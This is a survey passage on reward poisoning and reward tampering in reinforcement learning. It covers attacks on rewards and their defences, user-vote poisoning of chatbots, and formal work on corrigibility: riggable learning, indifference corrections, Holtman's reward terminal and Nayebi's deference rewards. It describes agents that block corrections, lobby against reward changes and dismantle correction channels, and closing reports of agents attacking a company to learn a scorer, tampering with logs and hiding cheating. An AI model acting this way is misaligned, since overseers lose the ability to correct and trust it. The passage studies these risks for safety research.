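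Suppose an agent has two buttons with apparent rewards of 0.55 and 0.45, and the attacker usually makes its chosen button's reward exceed the other's by 0.1. The true rewards could be 0.55 and 0.45, 0.1 and 0.9, or any other pair that the smallest attack would turn into the apparent rewards. In every such pair, the attacker took as much from one button as it added to the other, so the true rewards average 0.5. An agent that chooses by tossing a fair coin therefore earns 0.5 on average, and no other policy guarantees as much.

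| True rewards | Trusts the rewards | Tosses a coin | Knows the true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The defence lowers the true score by 0.05 when nobody has poisoned the rewards and raises it by 0.40 when the true values are 0.1 and 0.9. In general, the defended policy's true score is at least as high as its score under the poisoned rewards, so the agent can calculate a guaranteed minimum for the true score without knowing the true rewards.

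In an example with four states, the best policy had a true score of 0.34 and the attacker's target policy had a true score of −0.42. (The paper's caption appears to swap the target's true and poisoned scores.) The defended policy scored 0.03, which recovers about 60% of the loss. The agent had only an upper bound of 0.2 on the attacker's lead, which was actually 0.1.

The guarantee depends on the attacker making the smallest possible change. If an attacker knew about the defence and gave its target policy a larger lead than the agent expected, the agent would trust the poisoned rewards. Banihashem and colleagues also show that in some environments the defended policy can, in the worst case, lose more than the target policy would.

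Robust estimation instead tries to limit the influence of false data. If a learner sees eleven rewards for the same step and an attacker changes five of them, the median still falls within the range of the true rewards. Other methods discard outliers or rely on a smaller set of trusted data, and some learners can tolerate a limited number of corrupted episodes. Banihashem and colleagues note that attackers can often get past such defences in supervised learning, where models learn from labelled examples.

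Taking the median would not protect against the penalty in the corridor, because the attacker changes every reward the learner receives at the goal, leaving no unaltered ones to compare. Discarding outliers can also harm a learner that nobody is attacking. In the hundred-step corridor, the first reward of 1 comes after thousands of zeros, so a filter might remove the only useful signal.

An owner who can calculate R independently can check whether the learner received the right rewards. But random checks are unlikely to detect an attack that changes few rewards. In the 10,000-step example, the penalty changes only about nine rewards, so checking 100 random steps would find one about 9% of the time. The same check would almost certainly detect the bonus for circling, which affects half of all steps. Checking every entry into the goal would reveal the penalty immediately, but the owner would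 have to know to check those steps.

Testing the finished agent under R would also expose the circling agent, but it might miss an attack that changes behaviour only in a few unusual situations.

### Votes that change a model for everyone

If the reward comes from users, an attacker can corrupt it without access to the training system. Zhang and colleagues point out that recommendation systems learn from clicks, purchases and viewing time, and chatbots can learn from users' replies. In their example, a chatbot compliments someone, who answers angrily so that the system records a negative reward. They also cite Tay, a chatbot that a group of Twitter users deliberately taught to make racist and misogynistic remarks soon after its release in 2016.

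Language models trained on users' votes have a similar weakness. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel et al., 2025) found that a single user who could only write prompts and vote on the answers could make lasting changes to a model's knowledge and behaviour. The changes affected everyone who used the model, because it was trained on the votes.

Limiting how much each account can contribute would reduce one person's influence but would do little about honest votes that reward the wrong thing, as users' ratings may have done with GPT-4o.

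## Agents that can influence their own future reward

If an agent can foresee that people will revise the shaping reward F, it may be able to get more reward by influencing the revision than by leaving it alone.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 for a task, and people will later choose a shaping reward F that will be worth either 2 or 5 to the agent, with equal chance. The agent can give up 1 unit of reward to make sure they choose the F worth 5, perhaps by flattering them, hiding a mistake or editing a file. If it leaves the choice alone, it can expect 10 + 3.5 = 13.5. If it interferes, it gets 10 + 5 − 1 = 14. Interfering raises the agent's expected reward whenever it has to give up less than 1.5 units, even though interfering doesn't help with the task.

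An agent has an incentive to influence how people revise F only if it considers rewards that come after the revision. Yang and colleagues noted, when discussing payments between agents, that an ordinary learner looks for benefits within one episode. If people change F between episodes, training doesn't reinforce such a learner's attempts to influence the change. The incentive appears when people revise F during an episode, when training consists of one long episode, or when the agent has learned to plan further ahead.

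### Riggable and influenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn what their reward is while already trying to maximize it. In its main example, a child choosing between banking and medicine asks one parent and adopts whichever career that parent names. Banking is the easier way to earn reward, so it is worth 10 and medicine 1.

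Here, a learning process is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible reward function based on everything the agent has done and observed. The process is riggable if the agent's policy can change the probability-weighted average of these reward functions. The opening example is riggable because the average value of F is 3.5 if the agent leaves the choice alone and 5 if it interferes.

A process is uninfluenceable if the environment alone determines the reward function, or its probabilities, so that the agent's actions can only reveal it. In symbols,

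P(reward function | history) = sum over environments of P(reward function | environment) × P(environment | history)

Any other process is influenceable. The same child can be in any of three situations, depending on what the parents would say:

| Parents' answers | Riggable | Influenceable |
|---|---|---|
| Always agree, with "banker" and "doctor" equally likely | No | No |
| Independent of each other, each answer equally likely | No | Yes |
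| Mother says "banker", father says "doctor" | Yes | Yes |

If the parents answer independently, each has a 50% chance of saying "banker", so the child's choice of whom to ask doesn't change the answer on average, though it does decide the child's career when the parents happen to disagree.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, then for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one that gives the same average reward function after every history. An agent would behave the same way under both.

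An unriggable process can still lead an agent to pursue the wrong outcome. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards without swapping the sides. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half whether or not it swaps, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap the agent is rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning, so it makes the swap.

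Riggable processes can lead an agent to give up reward it was certain to get. Suppose the mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother lowers the agent's reward by 1 whichever career the child ends up with.

| Choice | Value if banking is the goal | Value if medicine is the goal | What the child receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | 1 |

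Asking the mother is worse under both reward functions, but the child does it because 9 is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice, and that every riggable process leads to one under some relabelling of its reward functions. The proofs assume that the agent knows the relevant probabilities and that each run has a fixed length.

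The researchers also trained Q-learning agents on a small grid with the two parents, some money and a stethoscope. They subtracted 0.1 from the reward for each step and treated the mother's answer as correct. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned not to ask. Until it asked, its reward was the average of the banker's and the doctor's, so it went straight for the money and valued this at 4.9. By the correct reward it scored −0.1, when it could have scored 0.9. When the mother would have said "banker", the agent walked over to ask her even though her answer never varied, which lowered its return from 9.9 to 9.5. The researchers built the flawed learning rule into these agents, so the experiments show what such a rule leads to but don't measure how often real training contains one.

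### What people would have chosen

Armstrong and colleagues propose using a counterfactual to make a reward-learning process uninfluenceable. The agent maximizes the reward function it would have learned if it had followed a fixed default policy. They compare this to telling an agent to maximize the reward that people would have written in an envelope if they had never turned the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but it learns nothing from doing so about what people would have written.

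In the opening example, the agent's reward would depend on the F that people would have chosen without interference. That F is worth 3.5 on average whatever the agent does, so interfering only lowers the agent's expected return by 1, to 12.5.

This protects the choice of F by taking some control away from the people who make it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that the agent may ignore a real revision if people would not have made it under the default policy. Trainers usually revise F because of something the agent did, such as circling, which the default policy might never have done. Armstrong and colleagues themselves say that a process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable.

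Everitt and colleagues also discuss agents that treat the intended reward as an unknown fact and people's feedback as evidence about it, much as inverse reward design does. Under their assumptions, such an agent's only incentive to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. However, the designer has to specify how feedback relates to what people want, and if the specification is wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction. The agent might also get information by unwelcome means, such as forceful questioning.

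### Reward tampering

Everitt and colleagues use the term "reward tampering" for inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward. An agent can tamper with the reward function itself, for example by changing its code or the feedback that people use to update it. It can also feed the function false information. For example, a self-driving car could exploit a fault in its GPS receiver so that it appears to have arrived. The cyclist that rode in circles was not tampering, because it exploited a badly designed reward without altering it.

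Whether an agent has an incentive to tamper with its reward depends on which reward function it uses to evaluate the future. Suppose the corridor agent currently gets a bonus of 0.3 for each move from A to B. The trainer will remove the bonus after one lap unless the agent gives up 0.1 of reward at the start to prevent this. The table shows the highest return each kind of agent expects.

| How the agent plans | Leaves the revision alone | Blocks it |
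|---|---|---|
| By the rewards it will actually receive | 1.20 | 1.48 |
| By its present reward, knowing that its behaviour will change | 1.27 | 1.48 |
| By its present reward, as if its behaviour would not change | 1.58 | 1.48 |

The first two agents block the revision. The second does so because its present reward favours circling, and it predicts that without the bonus it will stop circling and walk to G. The third expects to keep circling anyway, so it sees no benefit in blocking the revision. It makes one lap, loses the bonus and then walks to G, as the trainer wanted.

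The first agent would have a strong reason to raise the bonus to 10 if it could. The second would not, because it would still value each move from A to B at 0.3.

Everitt and colleagues show the same differences in a grid world where an agent is supposed to collect diamonds. Its reward function mistakenly rewards rocks, but a person will correct this if the agent passes by. The agent can also change the rewards by stepping on certain tiles. An agent that plans for the rewards it will actually receive makes both rocks and diamonds valuable and collects both. An agent that plans with its current reward function, and foresees that the function can change, avoids the person and collects rocks. An agent that plans with its current reward function but ignores possible changes passes the person and then collects diamonds.

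They use causal diagrams to prove that an agent of the last kind has no incentive to influence its reward function. The proof assumes that the function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that the reward for a state depends only on that state. The first assumption would fail if others could read the function, and the agent might then change the function to convince them that it would cooperate.

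An agent that ignores future changes doesn't resist correction, but it also doesn't prevent accidental changes, and it may still falsify the information that the reward function receives. Everitt and colleagues suggest basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations, so that a car that knew about its GPS fault would earn nothing by exploiting it. This works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly.

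### Compensation for every revision

Indifference methods leave people free to revise the reward but remove the agent's interest in the outcome. In the version that Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, the agent receives a one-off correction when the reward changes:

correction = expected return under the old reward − expected return under the new reward

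Suppose the current F in the opening example would be worth 3.5 if nobody changed it. The correction adds 1.5 if people choose the F worth 2 and subtracts 1.5 if they choose the F worth 5. The agent still gets 13.5 if it leaves the choice alone, but now gets only 10 + 3.5 − 1 = 12.5 if it interferes.

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate this with a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later serves drinks. It earns 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. It loses 1 if a person checks a customer's age and finds that the robot made a mistake, but such checks are rare. The robot therefore gives everyone a wristband, for an average return of 0.99 per customer, compared with about 0.50 if it gives them only to people who look old enough. With a correction when it switches from wristbands to drinks, the robot gains nothing from extra wristbands and gives them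 only to people who look old enough.

If the agent knows how its world works and can calculate the correction exactly, it provably acts optimally for the old reward before the change and for the new reward afterwards.

Potential-based shaping removes the incentive without a separate correction. Under the conditions of Devlin and Kudenko's proof, an agent that could choose its own later potentials would gain nothing overall by doing so. Potential-based shaping doesn't help if F is meant to change the agent's final behaviour, and an agent might still interfere with the potentials before it has learned that later rewards cancel the gain.

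Indifference gives the agent no reason to protect the channel through which people send revisions. Suppose the channel is about to fail and repairing it would reduce the agent's reward by 0.1. The agent expects a reward of 13.5 whether or not a revision arrives, so it won't make the repair. If it could use the channel's parts to earn an extra 0.1, it would take the channel apart. Armstrong and O'Rourke also note that an agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting the correction. They suggest changing the formula slightly so that the agent would lose something by deleting it, and hope for later methods that make agents help people to correct them.

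*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a simple version of the correction, in which an agent that shuts down receives the reward it expected to get once it had reached the off button. The agent can still have an incentive to avoid the button, because it might have expected more reward if it had stayed away. The paper suggests instead giving the agent the reward it would have expected if it had avoided shutdown.

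### An input terminal for new rewards

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) describes an agent whose reward people can revise repeatedly. The agent has a permanent "container" reward function that refers to a "payload" reward function, which authorized people can replace through an input terminal. Each time they do, the container adds a correction for the difference in expected return, to make the agent indifferent to the replacement. The payload could be R + F, with people changing only F, but the design also lets them change R.

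In the corridor, removing the bonus of 0.3 while the agent is at A lowers its best return from 1.58 to 0.90, so the agent would receive the difference, 0.68, at that moment. Its return from the start is then 1.58 with or without the revision, and giving up 0.1 of reward to block the revision would only reduce its return.

Holtman proves that the agent always acts as though its current payload will never change, like the agent in the last row of the corridor table. This requires the terminal to keep an accurate record of the previous payload. Holtman also proves that the agent is indifferent to who or what controls future payloads. This requires the same condition, and also that the signals inside the agent's computer affect the rest of the world only through the agent's actions.

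Holtman tested the design by simulating a car factory. The first payload gives a reward of 2 for a petrol car and 1 for an electric car, but after the agent's sixth action, people replace it with one that gives −2 for a petrol car. The agent can delay this change by building nine petrol cars instead of ten and using the leftover resources to lobby. The agent with the correction never lobbied. Without the correction, it lobbied whenever lobbying had enough effect, and when the effect was strong enough, it prevented the change altogether.

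In a second simulation, some of the lobbying returned. People who saw the factory ignoring their new payload would eventually attack it and disable its petrol-car machinery. The agent with the correction never ignores the payload, but the correction depends on what it would have earned by ignoring it. That imagined future includes the attack, so the agent can gain by delaying the real change, which also delays the imagined attack. It lobbied when each lobbying action delayed the change by 0.4 to 0.8 time steps, but not when the delay was 0.3 or less. At 1 or more, the imagined agent could hold off the attack by itself, so the real one had no need to lobby.

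Acting as though nothing will change causes other problems, which Holtman calls "bureaucratic blindness". In one simulation, the agent stopped production just before the change to build extra petrol-car machinery that it never used. In another, it skipped maintenance on the electric-car machinery, which broke soon after people asked for electric cars. Holtman fixed this with a large penalty for losing the ability to build electric cars. People can add such penalties through the terminal, but they have to anticipate which abilities they will need.

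The physical terminal is also vulnerable, because the agent is indifferent to the signals but not to the hardware, which it might dismantle for spare parts. It might also build other agents without a terminal. Holtman treats the design as one of several layers of safety.

### Deference ahead of the task

Under indifference, the agent loses no reward when it is corrected, but it can also be rewarded for accepting correction. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) describes an agent with five rewards. In order of priority, they are for deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects and doing the task. The agent maximizes a weighted sum of these rewards, with weights far enough apart that the task reward can't outweigh the other four.

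The deference reward is 1 if the agent proposes an action and waits for approval, and −1 if it acts without approval or shuts itself off. If the three middle rewards are left out, the deference reward's weight must be larger than the largest possible absolute value of the task return. If that limit is 15 in the opening example and the weight is 16, leaving the revision to people returns 13.5 + 16 = 29.5, and interfering returns 14 − 16 = −2. Unlike an indifferent agent, this one gets a lower return if it interferes, even when interfering carries no other penalty.

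For a single decision, Nayebi proves that every optimal policy waits for approval, keeps the off switch working and tells the truth. The proof assumes that the task reward has a known limit and that the weights are far enough apart. If the agent has learned the rewards imperfectly or plans imperfectly, the chance of a violation is at most proportional to the size of these errors.

Deference doesn't guarantee a good result, because people may approve something harmful. To prove that people benefit on average, Nayebi assumes that they turn the agent off whenever their evidence suggests its action would be worse than shutdown. He also assumes that shutdown does no harm on average.

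The theorem for many steps can apply only if the discount factor γ is below 1/9, which excludes the corridor's 0.9 and almost any task that requires planning. This limit follows from the requirement that each safety margin exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the largest possible reward for one step. The smallest margin is at most the fourth weight, and M is more than four times that weight because it includes the four largest weights.

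The condition is meant to stop later rewards from outweighing the reward for deferring now. An agent that gave more weight to future rewards might disobey once to avoid a shutdown that would end its rewards for deferring. Even with γ = 0.05, the bound on the probability of a violation over five steps multiplies the errors by about 168,000, as well as by other factors. The guarantee that people benefit over many steps also requires the worst expected task reward to be at least as large as the limit on that reward, so the task would have to go perfectly every time.

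Nayebi acknowledges that the method depends on accurate measures of deference, truthfulness and side effects. An agent could exploit a faulty measure just as it could exploit any other reward. Someone might also remove the five rewards from an agent. Nayebi proves that no program can determine, for every altered agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. Checking whether it will break them within a limited number of steps is feasible.

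### Evidence from trained models

Most of this work consists of proofs and simulations of ideal planners in small worlds. Everitt and colleagues wrote that reinforcement-learning agents mostly could not tamper seriously with their rewards. They mentioned a possible exception, the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more "likes".

That judgement of what agents can do is now out of date. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face mainly to learn how an evaluation's scorer worked. This finding concerns a test score, not a shaping reward. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a post with the same title that agents tried to tamper with logs and to trick the scorer into accepting cheats.

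The incident is strong evidence that capable agents will sometimes put effort into how they are scored. It is weaker evidence about the incentive in the opening example, because the scorer already existed and the agents were not trying to change a reward that people had yet to choose. The coding model that Baker and colleagues trained, which kept cheating but stopped revealing its intentions, is also weaker evidence about that incentive. It was avoiding a penalty already in force, and ordinary training can produce that behaviour without the model planning for later revisions to its reward.
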